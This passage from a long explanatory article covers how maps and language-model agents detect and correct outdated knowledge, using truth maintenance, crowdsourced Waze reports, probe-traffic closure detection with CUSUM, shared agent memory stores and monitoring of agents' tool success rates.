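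Deprecation notices announce changes to the service itself. Two internet standards define headers (extra lines in a server's reply) for these notices. One gives the date from which developers should stop relying on a function, and the other gives the date on which it is likely to stop working. An agent receives these headers in the service's ordinary replies, but many programs drop them and pass only the body of the reply to the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent's stored notes on how to call a service become invalid when the interface changes, and describes version tracking for such notes as essential but rarely implemented.

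For these feeds and notices to help agents, publishers need to give each record a permanent identifier and its own version number, report deletions as well as additions, and keep old messages so that an agent that was offline can catch up. For road events, ITS JPO recommends identifiers that no two publishers will produce by chance, and says a later version may require them.

Even good change notices could not easily have prevented the payment to a stranger described earlier. The contacts service would have had to announce that the phone number now belonged to someone else, and the assistant would have had to subscribe to changes to that number, which it had used only once, while finding the payment account.

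### Finding every belief that depends on the change

A route planner can apply a closure notice easily because a route is a list of road segments, and the planner can search the list for the closed one. An agent's notes rarely come with a list that can be searched this way. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a review at 3 pm is feasible and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts only the first note, so an assistant that corrects only that note still books the review.

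Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a system that stores each belief together with its reasons. A belief is either "in", meaning that the program currently accepts it, or "out". A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. The plan "take Mill Road" might require "Mill Road leads to the station" to be in and "Mill Road is closed" to be out. When a closure notice arrives, "Mill Road is closed" comes in and the reason for the plan fails. The system then takes out the plan and anything that rested on it, such as "leave at 8:10", unless there is another valid reason for it. When the road reopens, the plan comes back in without any new reasoning. The system also has to avoid keeping two beliefs in when their only remaining support is each other.

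In 1986 Johan de Kleer published a variant that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, so a program can consider several possible situations at once. Both systems need an explicit record of the reasons, which prose notes usually lack. Some stored items are even harder to keep current. *ChurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company data, points out that a rule for replacing outdated facts cannot refresh a stored total, because the total is not one of those facts. Replacing a sales figure therefore leaves the old sum in place.

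*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Doyle's approach to the notes of language-model agents. Suppose an agent has a note that a hotel has rooms, a recommendation based on that note and a booking decision based on the recommendation. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI marks the note as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification and the decision as historical only. A similar note that doesn't depend on the hotel's availability stays active. The old text remains, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. PACMI got all of these questions right, compared with 42% for a method that rewrote notes in place.

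Across 300 questions in 100 constructed cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, against 90% for the best rival. Little of this gain came from following dependencies. When the researchers switched that step off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six older notes and the model received up to five items at a time, so it nearly always had the new information anyway. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question mattered much more, and overall accuracy fell to 83% without it. The researchers also gave PACMI the correct links between notes, which a real agent would have to find.

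StateGraph, a system by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, tries to find which notes depend on others. For each pair of notes that might be connected, it uses a language model to check whether the second would still hold if the first were false. If the second would not hold and nothing else supports it, StateGraph withdraws it when the first one fails. If the link is weaker, StateGraph marks the second note as uncertain.

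The researchers wrote 50 test cases and scored each system on whether it flagged the notes that a change had undermined and left the others alone. StateGraph scored 79.5%, and the best existing memory system scored 64.3%. The gap was smaller for notes one step away from the change (82.7% against 75.8%) than for notes three or more steps away (75.1% against 49.1%). A version that marked every linked note as stale, without checking the links carefully, raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn notes from 5.2% to 25.0%.

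StateGraph's initial search proposed only 62.5% of the real links. The same model proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The exact scores mean little because there were few cases and all came from the researchers, but the finding that distant consequences are harder to catch is plausible.

Both systems act only when new information arrives, so they don't update their notes after an unannounced change. Some benchmarks announce the change to test how a system responds. One part of *MemShift* (2026) changes half of the definitions that a personal memory relies on and notifies the memory of the changes. Because the memory doesn't have to detect the changes itself, continuing to use an old definition means it failed to repair its notes.

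WK-Drift, a benchmark by Banerjee, Moshtaghi and Chadha (2026), does the same for stored procedures. According to Ren and Zhang, it pairs question answering, programming and clinical tasks from before and after a change. The agent receives a structured record of the change, so the benchmark tests whether the agent can update what it has stored. WK-Drift has no matching set of tasks in which nothing changed, so lower scores after the change could partly reflect harder tasks.

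Ren and Zhang's main finding is that an agent can do worse with outdated procedures than with no stored procedures at all. An agent that learns of a change but cannot work out which steps it affects may therefore do better to discard the whole procedure and start again.

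## Reports from other travellers and how long a correction takes

When no authority announces a closure, the drivers who reach the barrier are the first to learn of it. If some of them report it in a navigation app, the app can warn the drivers behind them. The warning takes time because a driver has to arrive, somebody has to file a report, other drivers have to confirm it, the company has to publish it, and other people's phones have to download it.

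### How long the wait is

Suppose that r vehicles an hour reach the closed spot and that a share p of their drivers report it. Reports then arrive at an average rate of rp an hour, so the average gap between them is 1/(rp) hours. If the company waits for k reports before it changes the map, the expected wait is k of these gaps:

expected wait = k / (r p)

The table shows the result for a company that requires three reports, on roads where 1% of drivers report. It assumes the company publishes the closure as soon as the third report arrives. The last step adds one minute on average, because the Waze app refreshes its traffic information every two minutes, according to *Waze Data Reporting* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

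| Average time from the closure until | 600 vehicles an hour | 20 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The first driver arrives | 6 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Somebody files the first report | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| The third report arrives | 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| Other phones show the closure | 31 minutes | 15 hours |

The wait varies widely around these averages. If drivers arrive at random, the third report takes longer than average 42% of the time and more than twice the average 6% of the time, which on the quiet road means more than 30 hours. Poor phone coverage can add to the delay, since Waze holds a report until the phone reconnects.

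The busy road gets its correction much sooner, but just as many drivers meet the barrier first. The average number is k/p, or 300 vehicles, whatever the traffic. To reduce it, a company has to require fewer reports or persuade more drivers to report.

A false closure takes longer to correct because it diverts the drivers who could report that the road is open. Suppose an app wrongly shows the busy road as closed and 90% of drivers go around it. Only 60 vehicles an hour remain, and the expected wait for three drivers to report that the road is open rises from 30 minutes to five hours. Waze's traffic check, described earlier, avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on drivers filing reports.

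### What studies of Waze have measured

Most published timings concern crashes and broken-down vehicles. Researchers compare the time of an event's entry in Waze with the time of its entry in an official record.

Waze users reported crashes 2 minutes 41 seconds before the California Highway Patrol did, according to UCLA's account of a study by researchers at two Californian universities. The researchers used 406,559 Waze reports and 7,776 police collision reports from June and July 2018. When several users reported the same crash, the earliest report came 4 minutes 3 seconds ahead of the police. Crashes with several reporters probably happen on busier roads, where the first witness arrives sooner, so the longer lead doesn't mean that extra reports speed up detection.

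Gu and colleagues compared Waze with Tennessee's log of road incidents and found that Waze reports came 2.2 minutes earlier for crashes and 7.8 minutes earlier for disabled vehicles. A comparison covering California, Florida and Virginia, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, found that they came 3 minutes earlier for crashes and 14 to 16 minutes earlier for disabled vehicles. The longer lead for disabled vehicles makes sense if people phone the police about a crash but not about a car on the hard shoulder.

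*Evaluating the Reliability, Coverage, and Added Value of Crowdsourced Traffic Incident Reports* (Amin-Naseri, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) used a year of data from Iowa. Waze reports came an average of 9.8 minutes earlier than those from a source based on probe data, and they covered 43.2% of the crashes and congestion in the state's records.

These leads show how far Waze was ahead of another source, not the detection delay, because that source itself learned of the event some time after it happened. They also leave out every event that nobody reported to Waze, which in Iowa made up more than half of the state's records. An average that included those events would look much worse.

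The studies disagree more about how many reports are true. Gu and colleagues could match only 26% of Waze's crash reports to an entry in Tennessee's log, and took the other 74% as a sign of crashes that the state had missed. In New Jersey, *Developing a Prediction Model for Real-Time Incident Detection* (2025) matched 15.6% of 119,481 crash alerts to a police report within one hour and 0.25 miles, and labelled the rest false. Police records omit many minor crashes, so an unmatched report could be a real crash or a false alarm.

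Goodall and Lee (2019), in *Comparison of Waze crash and disabled vehicle records with video ground truth*, checked Waze reports against camera footage from 2.7 miles of urban freeway. According to Gu and colleagues, 2 of 40 crash reports were false, as were 131 of 560 reports of disabled vehicles. Most of New Jersey's unmatched alerts are therefore probably real, although one stretch of freeway is weak evidence about a whole state.

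The video study also shows why a company might wait for a second report, since few imaginary incidents are reported twice. Only 125 of the 560 disabled-vehicle reports were the first report of a real vehicle, and most of the other true reports were repeats. If no two false reports concerned the same spot, a first report was true only 49% of the time, even though 77% of all reports were true.

No similar study of closure reports seems to exist. The nearest evidence is about floods, which can also block a road for hours. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Flood Incident Reports using Waze Data*, Praharaj, Zahura and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model from flood reports by city staff in Norfolk, Virginia, and data on rain, tides and terrain. The model rated 71.7% of Waze's flood reports as trustworthy. But nobody went to look at those roads, and one of the model's inputs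 was each report's distance from other reports, including those from Waze, so mistaken reports close together could have raised each other's ratings.

The crash figures probably overstate how well the method works for closures, because most of the crashes happened on busy roads, where the formula gives short waits. On a lane with 20 vehicles an hour, the council would usually have hours to announce a closure before the third driver's report arrived.

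### Confirmation, reputation and expiry

According to Waze's *Report road closures*, reporting a closure changes the reporting driver's own route immediately, but other users see the closure only after more people report it. This is sensible, since the driver at the barrier needs no confirmation.

Each additional report that a company requires delays a correction by 10 minutes on the busy road in the table and by five hours on the quiet one. In the earlier example of closure reports, a second independent report raised the probability of a closure from 17% to 98%, which is well worth a 10-minute delay but may not be worth a five-hour one. This is another reason to use different thresholds for motorways and lanes.

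A company could also accept a single report from someone it trusts. Waze ranks its users from 1 to 6, and the New Jersey study found that the odds of an alert matching a police record were 41.5% higher for users of rank 5 than for those of rank 1. But the second report in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 200, so Waze's rank is a weak substitute for a second report. Users raise their rank by driving farther and editing the map, and a score based on whether their past reports proved true might work better.

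Maps also have to remove outdated reports. McNeal explains that Google Maps asks drivers to confirm an incident and removes it if nobody does. When this process failed in October 2026, old reports stayed up for hours or days in Chicago, Indianapolis, Minneapolis and elsewhere. Waze removes a report sooner when users tap "Not there".

Automatic expiry removes a report that nobody confirms, on the assumption that the incident is over. That is reasonable on a busy road, where somebody would have confirmed a crash that was still there. On the quiet road in the table, reports arrive every five hours on average. If they expired after an hour, a true report would have only an 18% chance of being followed by another before it expired. Three reports would hardly ever be live at once, so the average wait for a correction would grow from 15 hours to about two weeks.

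The app could avoid this by dropping a crash report after a set number of drivers, say 200, have passed without confirming it. That would take 20 minutes on the busy road and 10 hours on the quiet one.

### Witnesses who copy each other

All of these calculations assume that each witness adds something new. In the Denver case, Li reports in *Google Maps detour stranded 100 cars on muddy Colorado road* that a crash on the road to the airport in June 2019 led Google Maps to offer drivers a detour that cut the estimated trip from 43 minutes to 23. Some cars got stuck in the mud, and about 100 more could not get past them, according to CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap*.

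One driver, Connie Monsees, later explained that she had kept going because "there's so many other people going, it must be OK" (quoted in NPR's *Google Maps Leads About 100 Drivers Into A 'Muddy Mess' In Colorado* (2019)). The other cars were presumably there because the same app had sent them. The queue would have looked the same whether or not the road was passable, so it was almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). A single car coming back would have been stronger evidence about the road than the whole queue.

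Reports in an app can depend on each other in the same way. Once a closure appears on the map, a driver who sees some cones may confirm it without checking whether the road is shut. Several drivers may also misread the same roadworks sign. By a standard formula, if the correlation between any two reports is c, m reports are worth m/(1 + (m - 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred reports are worth about five independent ones, and no number of further reports would raise the total above five.

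False reports made in bulk are an extreme case, because one person may control many accounts. Waze asks users to report no more than about once a minute. It blocks users it flags for excessive reporting, first for 24 hours, then for 7 days, then for 30 days. These limits restrain a single account, but they don't stop someone who spreads reports across many. Requiring more reports before accepting a correction makes an attack harder, but it also delays honest corrections, especially on roads with little traffic. A company can instead check the reports against something the reporters don't control, such as whether vehicles are still getting through.

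### Agents that correct one another

Language-model agents can warn each other too. An agent may follow a stored instruction and find that it no longer works, perhaps because a software library has renamed a function. If the agent records the fix where other agents will look, they can avoid the same failure.

Mozilla.ai's cq (*cq*, 2026) is a shared store of notes that agents search before they start unfamiliar work. An agent that learns something proposes a note, and other agents confirm notes that work or flag outdated ones. Wilson's *A Stack Overflow for agents* demonstrates cq with an agent that used an outdated GitHub Action, a packaged step for building software. After a correction, cq saved the right version for later agents.

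Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a test version of a similar service in June. An agent drafts a post, its owner reviews the draft, and agents that later try the fix report whether it worked.

These services are at an early stage. When Mozilla.ai launched its public store, only its own staff could add notes, according to *cq exchange*. freeCodeCamp's *How to use Context Hub (chub) to build a companion relevance engine* describes how Context Hub, a library of documentation for coding agents, keeps an agent's annotations on the user's machine and sends feedback to the maintainers. *Crowdsourced context for coding agents* announced a plan to let agents share what they find, but nobody had built it yet.

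The formula for drivers also applies to agents, with r as the number of times they use a fact per hour. Agents have a large advantage because a program can report failures automatically, while a driver has to decide to tap the screen. If 600 agents an hour call the same function and half of them report that it has changed, three reports arrive in 36 seconds on average. For a company's internal tool that agents use 20 times a day, the wait is about seven hours at the same reporting rate. Human review can cancel the advantage, because a reviewer who checks new notes once a day adds 12 hours on average, however often agents call the function.

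Sharing works best for knowledge that many agents use, such as how to call a public service. It helps less with facts that only one agent needs. In the earlier example of the assistant that paid a stranger, no other agent had a reason to look up the friend's payment account, so none could have reported the change.

Passing on a correction takes little time once an agent has written it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service whose maker employs several of the researchers. In a small test with eight facts, a new fact became visible to other agents after a median of 0.83 seconds. In all 90 cases where two contradicting notes both entered the store, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds.

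Yet MemClaw caught only 98 of 200 contradictions. A duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 notes before MemClaw could check them for contradictions. A note that a service runs in one region looks almost identical to a note that it runs in another, so the filter can discard the correction as a repeat of the error. The test notes were unusually repetitive, so the filter may reject fewer corrections in real use.

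### Keeping bad notes out

A shared store needs a confirmation threshold for the same reason a map does. In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents in separate simulated environments share notes, with at most one vote per attempt at a task. A note enters the shared store only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate reaches 35%. By their formula, this lower end is 27% after one supporting attempt and 42% after two, so a note needs two supporting attempts to enter. If a third attempt contradicts the note, the figure falls to 25% and MemCo removes it.

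The researchers compared this with a rule that used the plain share of supporting votes, under which a single success counts as 100%. The cautious rule cut the store from 736 notes to 426 and raised the success rate on simulated household tasks by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. That gain could be chance, since it comes from one comparison, and other thresholds that left between 294 and 735 notes gave similar results.

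MemCo also keeps some facts out of the shared store. A kettle's location stays with the agent that saw it, while the procedure of filling a kettle before heating it goes to every agent. This should also reduce staleness, since such procedures change less often than kettles' locations. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that other users' experience helps most when an agent has none of its own, and that larger pools of notes do not necessarily improve results.

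The MemCo tests used environments that did not change, and a count of all votes would react slowly if they did. Suppose 20 attempts have confirmed a note about a web service, and the service then changes. By MemCo's formula, the note would stay in the store until 23 attempts had failed. A well-confirmed note would therefore mislead more agents than a new one. Counting only recent votes would shorten the delay, but a rarely used note might then never have enough votes to stay in the store, much like a report that expires on a quiet road.

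Agents also make poor independent witnesses. Mozilla.ai's *Proposal* for cq gives the example of three agents independently confirming a fourth agent's note, and it requires confirmations to come from varied sources. But the three may run on the same model, with the same outdated training data, and may have read the note before they tried it. They may also confirm it just because nothing visibly failed. According to cq's *Quickstart*, a note starts with a confidence of 0.5, which rises as other agents confirm it. It therefore rises without any new evidence if those agents only repeat what they read.

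One remedy is to store what the agent observed, such as a service's error message, next to its conclusion. Another is to record where each note came from. In Margalit and colleagues' test, MemClaw traced all 50 chains of four linked notes back to the agents that wrote them. A store with such records could count three notes copied from one observation as a single report.

Both remedies fail if a model keeps merging notes into summaries. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents did better on a series of puzzles when they could keep their original records than when they had to condense them into general lessons. Condensing would especially harm corrections, because a summary may omit how many agents saw the change or when they saw it.

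## Inferring a closure from missing traffic

Most drivers who turn back at a barrier never report it, but many have phones or cars that send their positions as they travel. Once a road closes, those positions stop appearing on it. A map company that knows how many vehicles to expect can use their absence to detect a closure that no authority has announced and no driver has reported.

### How HERE detects an empty road

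HERE's *Method, apparatus, and system for detecting road closures based on probe activity*, a patent from a company that supplies maps to carmakers and app developers, describes a method with four steps:

1. A program collects positions over a year or so, works out which road each vehicle was on, and learns the normal number of probe vehicles per interval on each stretch. It can keep separate averages for different times.
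2. It counts the vehicles in the latest interval.
3. It calculates how probable such a low count would be if the road were open.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, it flags the stretch as potentially closed. Another program or a person with a traffic camera can then check, and in rare cases the company may ask a driver to go and look.

In HERE's example, 12 past intervals had between 4 and 12 vehicles each, with an average of 8.83. If vehicles arrive independently at a steady average rate m, the number in one interval follows the Poisson distribution:

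P(k vehicles) = exp(-m) m^k / k!

With m = 8.83, the chance of exactly 7 vehicles is 12%, the chance of 1 is 0.13%, and the chance of none is 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,800.

This is the chance that an open road has an empty interval. The chance that an empty road is closed also depends on how common closures are. If 1 road in 1,000 is closed at any moment, and closed roads are always empty, one empty interval raises the probability of a closure to 87%. A company that watched 100,000 such roads in 15-minute intervals would still get about 1,400 false alerts a day.

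The result also depends on the statistical model. HERE fits a bell curve to the same 12 counts and calculates a 1.59% chance of 4 or fewer vehicles. A Poisson distribution gives about 6%, so a 5% threshold would flag the road only under the bell curve. One of the 12 normal intervals had only 4 vehicles, which suggests that the bell curve underestimates the chance of such low counts. HERE's method can score several recent intervals together to avoid reacting to a single odd count.

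### Why quiet roads come last

On a road that averages 0.5 probe vehicles per interval, 61% of intervals are empty even when the road is open. The chance of n empty intervals in a row is exp(-0.5n), which falls to 0.015% after about 18 intervals. With 15-minute intervals, that is four and a half hours instead of 15 minutes.

In general, the evidence depends only on how many expected vehicles did not appear. The table assumes that 10% of vehicles send their positions to the company and that traffic is steady. The last column repeats the earlier example in which 1% of drivers report a closure and the company waits for three reports.

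| Traffic on the road | Time until 8.83 probe vehicles are missing | Average time until the third report |
|---|---|---|
| 600 vehicles an hour | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 20 vehicles an hour | 4.4 hours | 15 hours |
| 20 vehicles a day | 4.4 days | 15 days |

Probe data is faster in every row because drivers don't have to do anything, but about 88 drivers still reach the barrier before the company has this much evidence. HERE's time windows follow the same pattern, ranging from 10 minutes or a few hours on a busy highway to several days or a week on a residential street.

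Suppose a company checks a sample of such alerts and finds that 80% are real closures overall, and 92% on low-volume roads. Both figures measure precision, the share of alerts that are correct, but not recall, the share of real closures that the method finds. A method can be very precise on quiet roads by waiting so long before sending an alert that it misses most short closures. Measuring recall would require a complete list of closures, which is hard to get for the roads where authorities publish least.

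An overall precision of 80% is just below the 82% needed in the earlier example before diverting 150 drivers an hour onto a narrow lane. An alert like this is enough to start a check, but on such a road it would not justify a detour by itself.

HERE's traffic service also relies on other sources, combining incident data from more than 100 providers with signals from vehicles, according to a HERE product sheet (2026). Even so, HERE's *How to report roads closed for events (Fiesta, parades, temporary closures)* warns that its app does not always show event closures immediately and asks users to report them.

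### Long gaps and avoided roads

A simpler rule uses the time since the last vehicle passed. Stanojevic, Abbar and colleagues tried this in *MapFuse: Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018), using two months of data from about 400 vehicles in Doha, Qatar. Their program tracks the average time between vehicles at each point on the map and treats the point as closed when the time since the last vehicle exceeds 40 times that average.

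Real traffic comes in bursts and thins out at night, so long gaps on open roads are much more common than the Poisson model predicts. Under that model, a gap of 10 times the average would occur about once in 22,000 gaps, and a multiple of 40 would be far more cautious than necessary. But at points with at least two trips a day, the longest gaps ranged from about 1 to 40 times the average, with no clear dividing line. Using a separate average for each time of day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

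The cautious rule, which waits for 40 times the average gap between trips, found one closure, a roundabout and the roads leading to it. At a point with two trips a day, that wait is 20 days, and most roadworks would be over by then. A smaller multiple would catch more temporary closures, but the researchers could not confirm which of the extra alerts were real. Only 18% of the points on their map had more than one trip a day, so this fleet's trips could provide very little evidence of closures on most roads.

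If a road was already closed when data collection began, there is no record of its normal traffic for comparison. For these roads, Stanojevic and colleagues calculated how often each point lies on the shortest routes between other points. A point that should be on a busy through route but has no vehicles is probably closed. They required at least 100 metres of such points, and inspection confirmed the handful of closures they found. The method also revealed roundabouts that the map wrongly showed as two-way.

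Drivers' detours are also evidence of a closure. HERE (2025) described work with RMIT University on a "shortcut method", which compares vehicles' paths with the shortest routes on the map. If drivers keep taking a longer route, the shorter one may be blocked. The method found blocked roads around the football stadium in Eindhoven during construction work. HERE says it suits places with little probe data, which makes sense because each detour is evidence of a closure, while a quiet road is often empty even when open. HERE reported better recall than machine-learning methods for roads missing from the map, but gave no figure for blocked roads.

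### The general theory of quick detection

Statisticians call the general problem of raising an alarm quickly, but rarely by mistake, quickest change detection. The best-known solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It is the running total from the earlier example of noisy measurements. After each measurement, a program updates its score W:

new W = max(0, old W + L)

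L is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more likely the latest count is on a closed road than on an open one. If an open road averages m vehicles per interval and a closed one averages c, the Poisson formula gives

L = (m - c) - k ln(m/c)

for a count of k. On the road in HERE's example, m is 8.83. Suppose that a closed road keeps 5% of its normal count, because of works vehicles and positions that the program has placed on the wrong road. Then c is 0.44, each interval adds 8.39 to the score, and each vehicle subtracts 3.00. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, keeps the average time to a false alarm to at least 10,000 intervals if the model is right. Here the road closes after the second interval:

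| Interval | Vehicles | L | Score W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | -21.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | -3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +8.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1 | +5.4 | 13.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after two intervals even though a vehicle appeared in the second. On the road that averages 0.5 vehicles per interval, an empty interval adds only 0.475, so the alarm takes 20 empty intervals. A stray vehicle cancels the evidence from about six empty intervals, whereas a rule that required an unbroken run of empty intervals would restart the count.

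Resetting the score to zero also helps to date the closure. Evidence of a closure builds up from the moment the road closes, so the last reset before the alarm is a good estimate of the closing time. HERE's patent describes a similar way to estimate this time, by comparing a model of the open road with a model of the closed one.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any rule whose average time to a false alarm is at least as long. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that this is approximately true when false alarms are very rare, and Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that it is exactly true. Both proofs assume independent measurements and known distributions before and after the change. Reducing false alarms still tends to lengthen the delay. Making them ten times rarer adds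 2.3 to the threshold, which lengthens the delay by about five empty intervals on the quiet road and usually by none on the busy one.

The assumption about traffic after the change affects how quickly a score detects it. Suppose that the works close one lane and traffic halves, to about 4.4 vehicles per interval. A score designed for a full closure falls by about 4.8 in an average interval, so it raises an alarm only after an unusual run of low counts. A rough calculation puts this at about 100 intervals, compared with about seven for a score designed for a halving of traffic. A company that wants to catch partial closures therefore needs to run several scores at once. *Many Steps into One* notes that most analyses of a wrongly specified CUSUM assume that the score still rises on average after the change, whereas here it falls.

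### Other reasons for an empty road

Neither the patent's test nor CUSUM can tell a closure from another cause of the same low count. Some causes leave other traces:

| Cause of the low count | What else the data would show |
|---|---|
| Closure | Vehicles turn round or go another way, and neighbouring roads gain traffic |
| Public holiday | Counts fall across the region |
| Passing train | Traffic resumes within minutes |
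| Data outage | Counts from one supplier fall on every road at once |
| Traffic jam | Vehicles are present but barely moving |
| Tunnel | Vehicles disappear at one end and reappear at the other |

Suppose that outages leave a road without position data 0.1% of the time, which is also how often the road is closed. Allowing for these outages lowers the chance of a closure after one empty interval from 87% to 47%. More empty intervals barely help, because an outage produces them as reliably as a closure does, so the probability can't rise above 50%. A normal count on the next road over would rule out an outage if both roads rely on the same supplier.

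*Road Closure Detection based upon Multi-feature Fusion* (2021) notes that methods based on falling traffic mistake jams for closures and miss closures that affect only one side of a two-way road. Its method looks for areas where traffic has dropped sharply, then uses changes in U-turns and in turns onto neighbouring roads to find the closed stretch. It was more accurate than existing methods on data from Chengdu, Shanghai and Beijing. INRIX's *Why crowdsourced and mobile sources fall short* says automatic detection produces false closures after sudden drops in traffic or satellite-positioning errors in tunnels. INRIX sells human-checked traffic data, so it has an interest in making this claim, but both errors are plausible.

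HERE has also sought a patent on using probe data to check closure reports from authorities and other sources. Mubarek (2020), in *Method, apparatus, and system for automatic verification of road closure reports*, proposes comparing the number of vehicles that drive through the reportedly closed stretch with the expected number, and counting vehicles that go around it. A vehicle seen before and after the stretch but not on it may have detoured, or may have driven through between two position reports. The program counts a detour if the time between the two sightings is much longer than the vehicle's usual reporting interval. It makes the calculation over both 5 minutes and an hour, since a short window picks up noise and a long one reacts slowly.

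Mubarek also uses vehicle speed. Vehicles that move slowly along a closed road are probably works or emergency vehicles, while fast ones suggest that the road is open. To keep a road's status from switching repeatedly, the program marks an open road as closed only when the probability of closure rises above, say, 0.75, and marks it as open again only when the probability falls below 0.25. A check like this should have caught the false closures on German motorways in 2025.

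### Closures that confirm themselves

Once an app shows a road as closed, missing traffic is no longer good evidence of a closure. Even if the app is wrong, it sends drivers elsewhere, so traffic falls and the road appears to be closed. Detours mislead in the same way, because drivers may be following the app's directions. Detours are independent evidence only if they happened before the app published the closure or were made by people who do not use it.

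Suppose the road in HERE's example is open, but the app diverts 90% of the road's traffic. The count falls from 8.83 vehicles per interval to 0.88. The CUSUM score above would rise by about 5.7 per interval, so the false closure would look more certain the longer the error lasted.

HERE's patent offers a partial remedy: treat the closed road as the normal state and raise an alert when vehicles appear that a closure would make improbable. If all the usual traffic were there, a test against the 0.44 vehicles per interval assumed for a closed road would show within one interval that the road was open. With 90% of drivers diverted, the open road carries only 0.88 vehicles per interval, and telling that from 0.44 takes about 54 intervals, or more than 13 hours. Leaving out slow vehicles, as Mubarek suggests, speeds this up. If it cut the count on a closed road to a tenth, the wait would fall to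 under an hour and a half.

Mubarek's separate thresholds make false closures last longer, because the evidence has to change more before a service marks the road open again. The service could also keep routing a few drivers along a road that may be closed, but this is acceptable only where the worst result of a mistake is a U-turn.

### Watching a fleet of AI agents

A company that runs many language-model agents can monitor their tools in much the same way, by tracking how often the agents call each tool and how often the calls succeed. If calls to a tool normally succeed 95% of the time and the operator wants to detect a fall to 50%, each failure adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, to a CUSUM score, and each success subtracts 0.64. Four failures in a row reach the alarm threshold of 9.21. After a fall to 50%, the alarm takes about 11 calls on average, which is about a minute at 600 calls an hour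 and more than half a day at 20 calls a day.

Researchers have begun to test parts of this idea. *Many Steps into One* uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should retire a stored piece of reasoning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to measurements such as tool success, retries and delays. The study covered 2,823 agent runs with real tools. The chance that a failing run scored higher than a healthy one was 88.5% for agents using one of Meta's Llama models and 79.4% for agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guessing would give 50%. The study looks for failures within individual runs, and many of those failures were caused deliberately, so it does not show how quickly an operator would notice that a tool had changed for everyone.

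The model behind an agent can also change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly tests of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each test asked for a single token, a word or part of a word, and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. The researchers didn't know the true dates of any changes, so they flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Like the 40-fold gap in Doha, this threshold would be needlessly strict if the data fit the assumptions of simple models. Such tests cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

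*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that lists what each stored procedure assumes about the outside world and tests only the assumptions the procedure depends on. Ordinary automated tests, which are less selective, raised false alarms in 40% of cases, while SkillGuard raised none in 599. On live services, 86% of the changes SkillGuard flagged were real by a conservative count.

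No published study seems to have used a falling number of calls across many agents to detect a changed tool. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying change detection to a stream of scores from a language-model system, but warns that each score may depend on earlier ones, whereas the standard theory assumes independent measurements. Calls can also fall for many reasons when the tool has not changed, such as customers being on holiday or an updated model choosing another tool. An operator could check for such causes by comparing the tool's use with that of similar tools, as a map company compares traffic on neighbouring roads.

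If the operator withdraws a tool after a false alarm, its agents stop calling it, so there are no successful calls to show that it still works. A few test calls an hour that don't send money or change records would be enough to fix this. Success rates also don't reveal changes that leave calls working. When the assistant paid a stranger, the payment went through, so the operator's monitor would have counted it as a success.

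## Checking the map against the vehicle's own sensors

Counting vehicles reveals a closure only on roads that enough vehicles use. A self-driving car can check its map without data from other vehicles by comparing what the map predicts at each point with what its cameras and laser scanner measure there. This works even on a lane that nobody else has driven for a week. But the car discovers a closure only when the barrier comes into view, and by then it may have few good ways to avoid it.

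### One reading that does not fit the map

Sensor fusion combines several measurements and a stored map into one estimate, giving more weight to the more reliable sources. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall in a car park. According to the map and the car's estimated position, the wall is 10 metres ahead, with a standard deviation (typical error) of 0.4 metres. The laser scanner measures 13 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

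A simple fusion program weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation. Here that gives 11.9 metres, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 metres, even though neither source puts a wall at that distance. Averaging makes sense only if both figures describe the same wall, so the program should test for that first.

The test compares the gap between the two figures with the gap that ordinary errors would produce. The two errors combine to √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 metres, so

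squared normalised difference = (13 - 10)² / 0.5² = 36

If the map is right and the errors follow a bell curve, this number stays below 3.84 in 95% of readings, which here allows a gap of up to 0.98 metres. A value of 36 or more would come up by chance about once in 500 million readings, so the reading, the car's estimated position or the map is almost certainly wrong.

### How a filter throws away the evidence of change

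A car's localisation program estimates the car's position by matching sensor readings to the map. Such programs commonly discard a reading as an outlier if it differs from the map by more than the limit. They do this because laser beams bounce off glass and puddles, and one bad reading could shift the estimate by almost two metres.

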